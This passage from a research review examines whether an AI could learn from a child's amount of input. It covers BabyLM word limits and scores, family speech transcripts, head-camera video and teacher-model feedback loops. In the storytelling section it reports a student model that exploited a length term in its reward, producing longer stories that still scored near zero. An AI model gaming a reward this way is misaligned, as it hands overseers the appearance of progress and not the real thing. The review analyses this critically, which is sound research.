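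On the best guess, the speech addressed to a child in five years contains 5 to 15 times as many bits as a person has retained about the language by 18. A developer may still need to supply most of that speech, because many of the bits in a sentence concern the occasion, such as who spilled the milk, and a learner may need many such sentences to work out what "spill" means. The 12.5 million bits also cover only knowledge of language, such as what "sorry" means, and not knowledge of when a person ought to say it.

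#### The much larger stream from the eyes

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that children take in far more data than text can provide. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, which is roughly 50 times his figure for the text used to train a large language model and over 40 million times the 23 megabytes of speech.

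He has since used a smaller figure. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told an audience in Paris that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through vision, about as much as all the text on the internet. His estimate of a child's visual data has therefore dropped from fifty times the amount of text to roughly the same amount, which shows how loose such estimates are.

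The 20 megabytes a second is also closer to a maximum than to an average. Zheng and Meister calculate that each eye has a million nerve fibres, that each fibre can send about 50 signals a second under strong stimulation, and that each signal carries about two bits. This gives at most 100 megabits, or 12.5 megabytes, a second for each eye. They also find that adults process only about 10 bits a second in tasks from typing to memorising a pack of cards. If a small child processed information at that rate for all 21,900 hours, the total would be about 100 megabytes.

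One objection is that the brain may absorb a great deal that nobody can report or act on. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to lines within a range of about 40 degrees rather than 180. Even if the kittens learned this perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This argument is good for the orientation of lines but much less convincing for faces or falling objects, where there is more to learn. The amount a child learns by watching could lie almost anywhere between the two totals.

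LeCun argues that video, although repetitive, teaches a lot about how the physical world behaves. He may well be right, but his figure is a poor measure of how much upbringing a child receives, because it counts an hour of looking at a wall the same as an hour of looking at a parent.

### What bits leave out

A recording of 1,340 hours of speech contains as many bits as the live speech did. But the number of bits doesn't measure the timing that made the difference in the babbling experiment, or the child being held.

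Even in adult conversation, some of the least informative words affect what the speaker says next. Listeners in the conversations that Bergey and DeDeo studied said "yeah", "mhm" or something similar about every 23 seconds. On average, what the speaker said became more predictable just before these responses and less predictable afterward. Bergey and DeDeo interpret the responses as a way for listeners to regulate how much new material they get. A child may influence a parent in a similar way by looking bored, but a recording can't respond to the child.

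Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It could measure how much a caregiver's next action depends on what the child has just done. For a fixed recording of any size, it would be zero, apart from coincidences. This makes it a better measure than file size for comparing a recording with a live caregiver, though it wouldn't measure whether a response was kind or useful.

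### From five to eighteen

Extending the budget to adulthood requires much more guesswork. If the daily rates stayed the same, an 18-year-old would have heard about 4,800 hours of speech addressed only to them, and adults would have spoken 83 million words nearby. Neither figure is very reliable. The Denver researchers recorded some children up to 68 months but left out everything after 48 months, because nobody had tested the software on older children.

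Care time is slightly easier to extend to later childhood. In the American survey, parents' care time roughly halves once the youngest child is six. Applying that to the middle case gives about 12,800 hours of care by the thirteenth birthday, of which 8,000 come in the first six years. The survey doesn't cover supervision of teenagers. Multiplying 12 hours a day by 18 years would give 78,840 hours, but few teenagers are supervised for 12 hours a day.

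School changes the kind of interaction as well as the amount. Six hours a day, 180 days a year, for 13 years would come to about 14,000 hours. Almost all of a teacher's talk is meant for the whole class of 25 pupils rather than for one child, so the measure that works for toddlers would miss most of it. Reading also matters more at this stage. Zheng and Meister estimate its rate at 28 to 45 bits a second, two to three times their rate for listening, so a keen reader could soon get more words from books than from adults at home.

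Older children also spend more of the day with other children, as !Xun children already do before the age of five. A budget that runs to age 18 would need to include hours with friends, rivals and classmates, but there are no daylong recordings of adolescents comparable to the Denver set from which to take a rate.

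## Training on recordings and text of a child's size

The cheapest way to supply a machine with the experience of a childhood is to train it on recordings or transcripts of one. A developer can copy a transcript or video at almost no cost, play it at any speed and repeat it as often as necessary, without paying a caregiver to be present. Most of the evidence on how much a machine learns this way comes from BabyLM, the yearly challenge that limits training text to roughly the number of words a child encounters. Fewer studies use video from children's homes, some of it recorded by cameras that the children wore.

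### BabyLM's word limits

BabyLM has two main tracks. Strict allows training on up to 100 million words, and Strict-Small on up to 10 million. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), these sizes reflect an assumption that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. The Denver recordings fall inside that range, at about 4.6 million adult words a year. At that rate, a child would take a little over two years to hear 10 million words and nearly 22 years to hear 100 million. If only speech addressed to the child counts, hearing 10 million words would take somewhere between three and eight years, depending on which study's estimate of the share of child-directed speech one uses.

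Entrants may use the organisers' text or assemble their own. Until 2025 they could train on the same text as many times as they liked. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for ending this. Models that made more passes had done better in 2024, which favoured groups with more computing power, and no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times. The rules now cap the total words a model trains on, counting repeats, at 100 million for Strict-Small and a billion for Strict, which usually means ten passes. This is still generous, because a child hears most remarks once and a billion words is over 200 years of talk at the Denver rate.

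The 2025 challenge also had separate tracks for models that learn from captioned images and for models that interact with a teacher model. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) merged these into the two main tracks because few people had entered them. No interactive entry had outperformed the Strict entries, and no image-trained entry had beaten the organisers' own models. The 2026 challenge added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together.

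### What the tests measure

The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other differs from it by one error, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%.

EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world in a similar way. For example, a model should assign "Tom lifted the box easily" a higher probability when the preceding text describes the box as empty than when it describes the box as full of bricks. COMPS tests whether a model attributes a bird's properties to an invented animal described as a kind of bird. The entity-tracking test describes objects being moved in and out of numbered boxes, and the model has to pick the contents of one box from five options.

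Since 2025 the organisers have also scored how closely models resemble people. One test checks whether people take longer to read words to which a model assigns low probability. Another checks whether models learn words in roughly the same order as children. In 2025 two more checked whether models matched people's preferences for the endings of invented words.

These tests mostly compare probabilities because models of this size are poor at following instructions. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing some tests with plain questions to the model, but concluded that models trained on so little data don't develop robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from text the model has just read. They cite evidence that the circuitry behind it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This is a serious limitation for someone planning an upbringing, because a learner without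 this ability would gain little from being told something once.

BabyLM can show how much language a model learns from a child-sized amount of text, but it was not meant to show whether the model also learns good values. None of its tests measures whether a model is honest or considerate.

### Scores beside people's

In 2025, 15 teams and individuals entered 32 models. The organisers gave separate awards for language tasks and for similarity to people. The table compares the winners with the best of the organisers' own models, most of which were versions of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, trained under the new limit.

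| 2025 entry | Words of text | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (won on language tasks) | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| MoEP (won on human-likeness) | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| Organisers' best score in each column | 10 million | 57.3 | 19.8 |
| Simple Diffusion (won on language tasks) | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT (won on human-likeness) | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 |
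| Organisers' best score in each column | 100 million | 63.0 | 26.5 |

The Strict winners scored below the organisers' best models, so the challenge made no progress at 100 million words that year. Although the Strict track allowed ten times as much text as the smaller track, its winning score on language tasks was hardly different, and the organisers' best score was less than six points higher. These scores are averages of tests with different scoring rules, so 58 doesn't mean 58% of a person's ability.

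BLiMP allows a direct comparison with people. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the 2025 language-task winner at 10 million words scored 71%, and the winner at 100 million scored 77%. Twenty paid volunteers each judged 335 of the pairs. Individually they scored close to 90%, and their pooled answers were right 96% of the time. The best BabyLM result in the paper is 86%, by GPT-BERT in 2024 with 100 million words.

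GPT-BERT's score at 10 million words is less clear, because Bazin and colleagues report 81% in one place and 71% in another. The organisers' version, trained with ten passes over the text, scored about 72% in the 2026 results that *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reproduces. If 81% was the score of the original entry, which had no limit on passes, extra passes may account for much of the difference.

Results from the 2026 leaderboard look similar, though the tests changed, so the overall scores aren't comparable with those of 2025. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compare ten Strict-Small entries as they stood on 8 September, separately from the official awards. The entry with the highest overall score came from an AI system at Zhejiang University that did the research autonomously. The ten entries scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, but between 17% and 29%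 on entity tracking, where guessing among five options would give 20%. On a test of everyday physical common sense, they scored between 36% and 41%, and guessing would give 37.5%.

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May was 80.75% for models trained on 100 million words. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best world-knowledge score was 59.5%, about nine points above guessing. People answer nearly all such questions correctly.

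The gap is wider for constructions that are rare in ordinary talk. To turn "the boy who can't swim can sing" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's "can" to the front, giving "can the boy who can't swim sing?" A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "can't the boy who swim can sing?" Bazin and colleagues describe an experiment that trained models on 9.6 million words of conversation with children and then tested which rule they followed. A transformer, the design that most current language models use, followed the English rule in 26% of cases, and an older type of network followed it in 15%.

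Children master nearly all of this by about five, according to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, after hearing an estimated 50 million words. The Denver rate gives less than half that number. On either figure, a child learns more grammar than these models do from a comparable amount of language, even though the models read their text ten times. Wilcox (2025), a review by the challenge's organisers, is more positive about the first BabyLM's results. It concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms that a human mind could plausibly use.

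### How little of the text is caregiver talk

The word limits match a childhood much better than the words do. This is the organisers' 100-million-word corpus for 2026:

| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| CHILDES, transcripts of conversations with children | 28.4 million |
| Children's stories from Project Gutenberg | 25.5 million |
| Film and television subtitles | 21.8 million |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15.3 million |
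| Conversations from the British National Corpus | 7.6 million |
| Telephone conversations | 0.2 million |

CHILDES, the Child Language Data Exchange System, is an archive of transcripts in more than 40 languages that researchers have pooled over decades. The BabyLM corpus includes the English part as child-directed speech, but Bazin and colleagues note that much of it is the children's own speech, so caregivers' speech makes up less than 28% of the BabyLM corpus.

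There is also very little more data to add. CHILDES, the main archive of English conversation with children, contains about 29 million words of English, collected from many families. Adults in Denver would speak that many words near a single child in a little over six years. The shortage is worse in other languages. In *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) tried to assemble text suitable for children in 45 languages. They reached the equivalent of 100 million English words in only nine languages, partly by adding film subtitles, and reached only about a million in 21 others.

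The entrants who won used even less caregiver talk. Bazin and colleagues worked out how much of each winning model's text was speech of any kind, and how much was speech to children:

| Winner | Transcribed speech | Child-directed speech |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, both tracks | 56% | 11% |
| 2024, both tracks | 19% | 10% |
| 2025, language tasks, 10 million words | 58% | 0% |
| 2025, language tasks, 100 million words | 58% | 29% |

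The 2025 winner at 10 million words was trained without child-directed speech, so leaving it out didn't prevent a good score. This doesn't show that such speech is useless, since the winners also differed in design.

#### Does child-like text teach grammar better?

An influential 2021 study by Philip Huebner and colleagues suggested that speech to children helps language models learn grammar. A small model trained on it learned about as much grammar as models trained on far more adult text. Francesca Padovani and colleagues tested this more widely in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025). They trained models on equal amounts of Wikipedia and transcribed speech to children, from the CHILDES database, in English, French and German. The English sets had 4.3 million words each. The English GPT-2 models scored 61% on the grammar test BLiMP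 whichever text they were trained on, and also 61% on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children. In most of the other comparisons, the Wikipedia models did better.

Padovani and colleagues also noted that in such comparisons a model may get a pair right because it has often seen the particular words. A test whose vocabulary suits one text will therefore favour models trained on that text. When they controlled for word frequency in each text, the child-directed speech still gave no advantage.

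Some results, however, favor child-oriented text. Bazin and colleagues report a 2026 study in which Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on constructions such as the question rule. After training on 10 million words, the model scored 65% with a child-oriented mixture and 49%, no better than guessing, with Wikipedia. With 50 million words, the scores were 69% and 57%. But only 18% to 40% of the mixture was speech to children, and scores did not clearly drop as the corpus grew and that share fell.

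The choice of text can also help one ability and harm another. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text with models trained on the same amount of text from Britannica. The BabyLM models scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP but 17 to 22 points lower on entity tracking.

Bazin and colleagues argue that if these models learned grammar as children do, making their training text more like a child's input should make a noticeable difference, and it mostly doesn't. They suggest that children may be sensitive to something that language models can't detect, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker. That would fit Byrnes's account, in which a social drive makes some experiences count for more than others. BabyLM models have no such drive, so the fact that caregiver talk makes little difference to them is weak evidence about a learner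 that has one.

#### Order and content

The talk in a childhood also goes from simple to complicated. BabyLM entrants have often tried to copy this order by sorting their text by sentence length, variety of words or grammatical complexity, but without consistent gains. Methods that choose the next text based on the model's current state have worked better, although nobody claims that they resemble a childhood. A developer probably doesn't need to preserve the order of a recorded childhood to teach grammar. These experiments don't address whether the order matters for character.

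The content may matter more for character. Choshen and colleagues report that models trained on the earlier BabyLM corpus could produce hate speech, and that a later analysis found the corpus more toxic than the text used to train some larger models. The corpus included racist and sexualised passages, and the organisers removed such material for 2026. Nobody had chosen it deliberately, so a child-friendly label does not ensure that a text is suitable for raising an AI.

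### A model for each of twenty families

Feng and colleagues studied what a model could learn from the talk in a single home, whereas most BabyLM text mixes the talk of many households with books and films. They used BabyView, a collection of about 1,500 hours of video from cameras that children wore between the ages of 6 and 36 months. Software transcribed the speech, and a newer version of VTC labelled who was talking, so the transcripts contain the kinds of error such classifiers make.

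Feng and colleagues kept the 20 families who spoke only English. Their transcripts contained 2.8 million tokens in total. Each family contributed between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, with an average of 142,000. At the Denver rate of 12,600 adult words a day, the largest contribution would cover less than two months of family life and the average one about 11 days.

They built 25 sets of training text. Twenty contained one family each, and one contained everything. The other four mixed the talk of 2, 5, 10 or 20 families but were cut to the size of the largest single family's transcript, which separates the effect of having more families from the effect of having more text. On each set they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-BERT, and repeated each training run five times from different random starting points. They also removed test questions containing words that never appeared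 in the transcripts. These are the averages for the larger GPT-2 model, known as GPT-2 small:

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (Zorro) | Word similarity | Inherited properties (COMPS) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Mixture of 2 families | 728,000 | 59.6% | 0.06 | 50.4% | 50.1% |
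| Mixture of 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6% | 0.04 | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| All 20 families in full | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Guessing would score 50% in three of these columns. Word similarity is the correlation between the model's and people's judgements of which words have similar meanings, so guessing would score about zero.

Grammar improved clearly with more text. The three designs other than GPT-2 small reached 63% to 67% on the full set. Mixing families made little difference when the amount of text stayed the same. The mixture of 20 families did slightly worse than the largest family alone with GPT-2 small, and slightly better with the other three designs. This suggests that the amount of talk matters more for grammar than the number of households it comes from, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to record a single upbringing.

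In every condition, the models did no better than guessing on the test of world knowledge. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may be too narrow to teach a model about the wider world, and that books and outings may have to supply the rest. But the small amount of text could explain the result equally well. The official GPT-2 model for BabyLM's 2026 Strict-Small track also scored only 50.6% on this test, after training on 10 million words of much more varied material. As the amount of text grew, Feng and colleagues' models generally improved faster when trained on synthetic dialogues than on the real transcripts.

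#### Which features of the talk predicted better models

Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families sometimes had scores that differed by several points. To find out why, Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of each set of text and used three statistical methods to see which features predicted scores for grammar, word similarity and inherited properties.

The feature that came up most often was how strongly one word predicts the next. A family that often says "brush your teeth" and "put on your shoes" gives a model regular pairings to learn. Variety in the sequence of word types, such as nouns and verbs, also came up repeatedly, as did the amount of speech by caregivers, the amount by children, and the number of times a caregiver's remark followed a child's. This evidence suggests that good training conversations combine predictable phrases with varied sentence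 structures and plenty of exchange between speakers.

This evidence is rather thin, however. Four models, three tests and three methods should give 36 lists of the ten best predictors, and the most frequent feature appeared in only nine of them. 175 features are also a lot to test on 25 sets of text, five of which reuse the other families' talk. Many of the features, including the counts of exchanges and of each person's speech, rise with the length of the transcript, so the finding that exchanges help may partly reflect the benefit of more text.

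Feng and colleagues then compared the models with the children. About every three months, parents had filled in a checklist of the words their child could say. The probabilities the models gave to words tended to be related to the ages at which children learned them, but they predicted those ages no better than a count of how often each word occurred.

### Recording what a child sees and hears

A transcript records little besides the words. "Put it there" means little to a reader who can't see what "it" is or where the speaker is pointing. Several projects have therefore recorded video and audio of early childhood, using cameras fixed in the home or worn by the child.

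The most complete finished record is the Human Speechome Project. Deb Roy, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fitted his house with 11 ceiling cameras and 14 microphones and recorded his son's first three years. He collected about 90,000 hours of video and 140,000 hours of audio from devices running at the same time, or roughly 8,000 hours per camera and 10,000 per microphone.

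For SAYCam, babies in three families wore a small head-mounted camera for around two hours a week from the age of about 6 months to 32 months, which produced more than 400 hours of video. BabyView followed with better cameras and more families. For the First 1,000 Days project, Uri Hasson's group at Princeton University has placed cameras and microphones in families' homes and aims to record most of the waking day for nearly three years.

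The table compares the hours with the 21,900 waking hours in the first five years. The figure for the First 1,000 Days assumes 12 hours of recording every day, so it is an upper limit.

| Project | Where the camera is | Hours per child | Share of five waking years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Speechome | Ceilings | 8,000 to 10,000 | 37% to 46% |
| First 1,000 Days | Around the home | Up to 12,000 | Up to 55% |
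| SAYCam | On the child | About 140 | 0.6% |
| BabyView | On the child | Under 75 on average | 0.3% |

A developer would want a record that covers most of a childhood from the child's point of view, and none of these projects provides it. Ceiling cameras can run all day, but they show the tops of people's heads and miss whatever happens outside the house. Head cameras show what the child was facing but cover less than 1% of the first five years. If all 1,500 hours of BabyView came from one child, they would cover about 7%.

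Access is another obstacle, because the recordings show family life, including arguments, illnesses and undressed children. Roy never released the Speechome recordings for general use, and researchers need permission to work with SAYCam. A company that wanted thousands of hours from one household would need a family willing to let it train a commercial product on nearly everything they said at home.

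#### Learning words from 61 hours of video

The best-known model trained on such video shows that models can learn something even from a small sample. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours over that period and yielded 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

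Their model had one network for images and another for words. Training made the two networks' outputs more similar when a video frame and an utterance came from the same moment, and less similar when the frame and utterance came from different moments. The data had no labels showing which object a word referred to. If "ball" often occurred while a ball was in view, the model would gradually associate the two.

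Vong and colleagues then gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's video. Across 22 words, it picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. Their model's accuracy dropped to 35% on clean pictures of objects that the child had never seen. The model had therefore learned something general about these words, but much of its success depended on familiar scenes.

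The test mostly used names of visible things, such as "car" and "crib". A frame can't show what "sorry" or "later" means in the same way. Bria Long and colleagues, who created BabyView, found that models trained on its video also improved with more data, but did worse, especially at vision, than models trained on curated images.

Roy's group also found that the child tended to learn a word earlier if his family used it in distinctive places, at distinctive times of day or alongside distinctive topics. This distinctiveness predicted the age of learning better than how often he heard the word. People say "breakfast", for example, mainly in the kitchen in the morning. Feng and colleagues could not have found such an effect in their transcripts, which don't include the speakers' locations. The finding is a reason to expect that models would learn more per word from full recordings than from text.

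### A recording answers the recorded child

Much of the usefulness of caregiver talk depends on the parent adjusting to one particular child: waiting, repeating, simplifying or changing the subject according to what the child has just done. A model trained on transcripts of that talk receives adjustments made for a different learner. For example, a parent may say "no, that's a goat" because the child has just called a goat a dog. The model may never have confused the two, and may instead be wrong about sheep, which the parent in the transcript had no chance to notice.

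Head-camera video has a subtler form of the same problem. The model trained on SAYCam benefited from a child who had already turned towards the ball, and from adults who named what he was looking at. Because the recording follows his interests, a learner with different ones could not pick up a toy he had ignored.

The difficulty is even greater for social instincts. Byrnes most often mentions the drive to care what others think of oneself, but the people in a recording have no opinion of the learner. Suppose the recorded child throws a spoon and his mother frowns. A learner could identify with the child and treat the frown as aimed at itself, but it did not throw the spoon and perhaps never would have. Reinforcement learners can learn to some extent from a record of another agent's actions and their results, but their estimates become unreliable for actions the record doesn't contain. Most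 of the actions available to a machine with a different body and different abilities would be missing from the record.

Recordings are better suited to supplying the talk a child overhears than the talk addressed to the child. A small child can overhear about 3,700 hours of talk between adults in five years, and the adults would have said most of it whether or not the child was listening. A machine could learn from such talk, including quarrels and reconciliations, without anyone having to reply to it.

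A developer can also make a recording somewhat responsive by choosing which part to play next based on the learner's mistakes. The 2025 winner at 10 million words did this on a small scale. It was trained to fill in hidden words, and the training method more often hid the words it predicted least accurately. A larger system could look for scenes about goats whenever the learner confused goats with dogs. This would work only if somebody had recorded a suitable scene, and the people in the scene would still be talking to the original child.

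## Using a language model as the caregiver

Unlike a recording, a language model can respond when a learner confuses sheep with goats. A teacher model responds to what a smaller student model writes, and the student learns from the response. BabyLM's word limits let researchers test whether a student gains more from this feedback than from the same amount of ordinary text. Students usually haven't gained more on grammar tests, although the feedback does change what they write.

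### How the loop works

Charpentier and colleagues describe a simple version that BabyLM's organisers built in 2025. The student is GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with 124 million parameters. The teacher is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion and which Meta released in 2024. Training runs for 20 rounds, each on a new portion of the BabyLM text:

1. The student receives the first 256 tokens of a passage and writes a continuation.
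2. The teacher revises the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant.
3. The student trains on the passage with the revised ending by predicting each next token, and makes seven passes.
4. It makes two more passes with preference training, which compares the two endings.

Step 3 is plain imitation. Preference training also uses the student's own attempt, as an example of what to avoid. The method here, called SimPO, calculates a score for each pair from the probabilities that the student gives to the two endings:

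> score = 2 × (average log-probability of the teacher's tokens − average log-probability of the student's tokens) − 1

Training changes the student's parameters to raise this score, which makes the teacher's ending more likely relative to the student's own. The adjustments get smaller as the gap grows.

Other experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the teacher gives only a score and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the student. Most versions also penalise the student for drifting too far from the model it was before feedback began. Because a score doesn't show the student a better answer, the student must already produce good answers occasionally for the training to work.

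In every version of these experiments, the programmer decides that the teacher's judgement matters. According to Byrnes, a child cares about a parent's frown because of innate drives. Here, the training code uses the teacher's response directly to update the student's parameters. The training loop therefore replaces those drives as well as the caregiver, and nothing in the student keeps producing the signal once the teacher is gone.

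### Learning words by trial and demonstration

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, built an early version of the loop around the way parents correct children. Their student was a GPT-2 model that started from random parameters. After every three steps of ordinary training came one interactive step, in which the student and the teacher each completed a sentence from its first five tokens. A separate model then scored both attempts. It had learned to estimate how many training steps a model had completed when it wrote a given text. The reward was:

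> reward = log(estimated step ÷ student's actual step)

A sentence typical of step 5,000 would earn a positive reward at step 500 and a negative one at step 50,000, much as parents celebrate a first word but expect more from a five-year-old.

The researchers then measured how quickly the student models learned common words. They counted a word as learned once the student's surprisal for it had fallen halfway from its highest level to its lowest. With BabyLM text, this took about 870 steps of plain training, 790 with the student's own attempts added, 400 with the teacher's demonstrations added, and 130 with both.

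The students with a teacher lost their early lead in word learning by the end of training, at 10,000 steps. By then they had about the same vocabulary as students trained for the same number of steps without a teacher, and they did about equally well on tests of language understanding. The early lead also depended on far more training than the student's own, since the teacher had trained for 100,000 steps and the scorer was a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

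In another experiment, Ma and colleagues stopped the teacher from using 40 of the test words, and students learned those words more slowly than with an unrestricted teacher. For common words in a collection of books, students needed about 1,260 steps, compared with 1,050 for plain training.

### The interaction track of 2025

Entrants to BabyLM's 2025 interaction track chose a teacher model from a short list of open models, the largest of which was the eight-billion-parameter Llama. The student model could receive the teacher's text or scores, but not its parameters or word probabilities. The student could train on at most 100 million words of outside text, including the teacher's and not counting repeats, and could write at most 100 million words of its own. Four participants entered ten models.

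The first three models in this table share the GPT-2 Small design, so they give the fairest comparison between interaction and plain text.

| Model | Teacher's role | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | None | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 Small (organisers' SimPO model) | Corrects endings | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2 Small (track winner) | Scores stories | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
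| GPT-BERT (best overall) | None | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

With a teacher, GPT-2 scored about a point lower on language tasks and more than three points higher on human-likeness. Switching to the GPT-BERT design, with no teacher, improved both scores by much more. The organisers concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as pretraining on ordinary text. The winning interactive entry scored higher overall than both Strict prizewinners (36.6 and 35.5) but lower than the best outside model in the Strict track (39.0), so the organisers' later statement that no interactive entry outperformed the Strict entries needs qualification.

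#### A third of a million stories

The winning entry came from Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Once Upon a Time*. They first trained the student on 90 million words, with ten passes. It then wrote 331,200 stories, all continuing the same opening about a faraway land, and Llama gave each one 0 to 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity. If quality and length are each a share of their maximum, the reward was:

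> reward = (quality + 0.4 × length) ÷ 1.4

Training also penalized the student for drifting from the pretrained model. Under the reward formula, a worthless story of the maximum length still earns 0.29 out of a possible 1. A student pretrained on only 20 million words ended up getting most of its reward from length. Its stories grew longer, but the teacher kept scoring them close to zero.

The paper's main claim is that a million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of plain text. The evidence is that a student model with 90 million words of pretraining plus the interaction scored higher than one with 500 million words and no interaction. But the scores came from the same teacher model that had supplied the reward during training, and only the first student had been trained on that teacher's scores, hundreds of thousands of times. No human readers checked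 the result.

The million-word count also apparently leaves out the 20 million words that the student wrote, because it comes to three words per story, the same as the number of scores per story. The interaction took 20 hours on a graphics processor, while pretraining on 900 million words took less than ten.

Tests that the student hadn't practised for are more informative. Its score on entity tracking, the test of which objects are in which box, rose from 30.3% before the storytelling to 33.1% after it. This small improvement is plausible, because keeping track of characters and objects is useful in a story. Scores on a set of language-understanding tasks fell by 0.7 points, and most other results hardly changed.

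### Teaching a student to converse

Models of this size are poor at conversation. When researchers asked BabyLlama, a 2023 BabyLM entry, what it liked to do in summer, its reply repeated the question, then stated that winter was about to begin and that the months were "hotter and colder". In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve such replies. Their student model, trained on 100 million words, responded to excerpts from telephone conversations. A Llama model rewrote each response to be more concise and coherent, and the researchers used preference training to make the student favour the rewritten version.

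The researchers then rated ten eight-turn conversations between students and the teacher. The better students wrote grammatical, connected sentences, but even they failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. The teacher's turns received the same ratings, so a weak partner may have made the larger model perform worse.

Parents adjust their speech as a child progresses, and a second experiment imitated this. A different teacher used increasingly difficult language, following a scale for foreign learners, and reversed the order in a separate run. The students' final scores on BLiMP, the grammar test, were 75.2% and 75.3%. The teacher imitated a parent only weakly, because it followed a fixed schedule regardless of what the student could do.

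Salhan and colleagues didn't train a student on the same amount of extra telephone talk without a teacher, so it's unclear how much the teacher contributed. How much text a student processed at once seemed to matter more than the teaching. With either of two kinds of preference training, students scored about 75% on BLiMP when they processed 1,024 tokens at once and about 56% when they processed 4,096.

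#### Real replies and invented ones

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, began with a student model trained only on ten million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They tested it with a caregiver's remark and two replies, the child's actual reply and one from another conversation. The student ranked the actual reply higher 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the organisers' SimPO model, which was trained on ten times as much text of more varied kinds.

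They then tried six kinds of further training:

| Further training | Preferred the real reply |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Preference for real children's replies over random ones | 68.4% |
| Preference for Llama's imitation of a child over random replies | 64.9% |
| Reward for using the same words as Llama's imitation | 62.0% |
| Reward for a similar meaning to Llama's imitation | 61.1% |
| Reward from another language model's rating | 60.6% |
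| Reward for replies that Llama finds likely | 63.7% |

Real children's replies helped most, and all four machine-made rewards made the student slightly worse at this task. Training on real replies had an advantage because it used the same kind of choice as the test, though with different conversations. The invented replies may have failed because they made the choice too easy. Llama wrote all the good replies and children had said all the random ones, so the student could choose correctly by learning to tell Llama's writing from children's speech.

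None of the methods improved grammar, and BLiMP scores stayed between 55% and 56%. Like Salhan's group, Padovani and colleagues did not compare their methods with an equal amount of extra plain text. Entity tracking rose from 30.7% to 36.0% with the language model's ratings, but fell to 16.2% with the reward for matching words. Scores on this test vary so much that it gives only weak support for the three-point gain from storytelling. Padovani and colleagues also found that, for their models, BabyLM's measure of word-learning order was based on only one to five words. This measure is part of the human-likeness score, so small gains in that score call for caution.

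### Rewards that copy real parents

A general-purpose chatbot may be a poor guide to how parents respond. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) instead used transcripts of real families to train small reward models, each of which predicted one kind of parental response to a child's utterance. A student model trained on what caregivers had said, then produced its own sentences and was rewarded when the reward model predicted that they were likely to get that response.

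The table shows the change in the chance that a sentence the student produced was grammatical, in percentage points.

| Parent's response that earned a reward | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence structure ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not having to ask "what?" or "huh?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging the child ("okay", "yeah") | No clear effect | No clear effect |
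| Staying close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Responding warmly ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |

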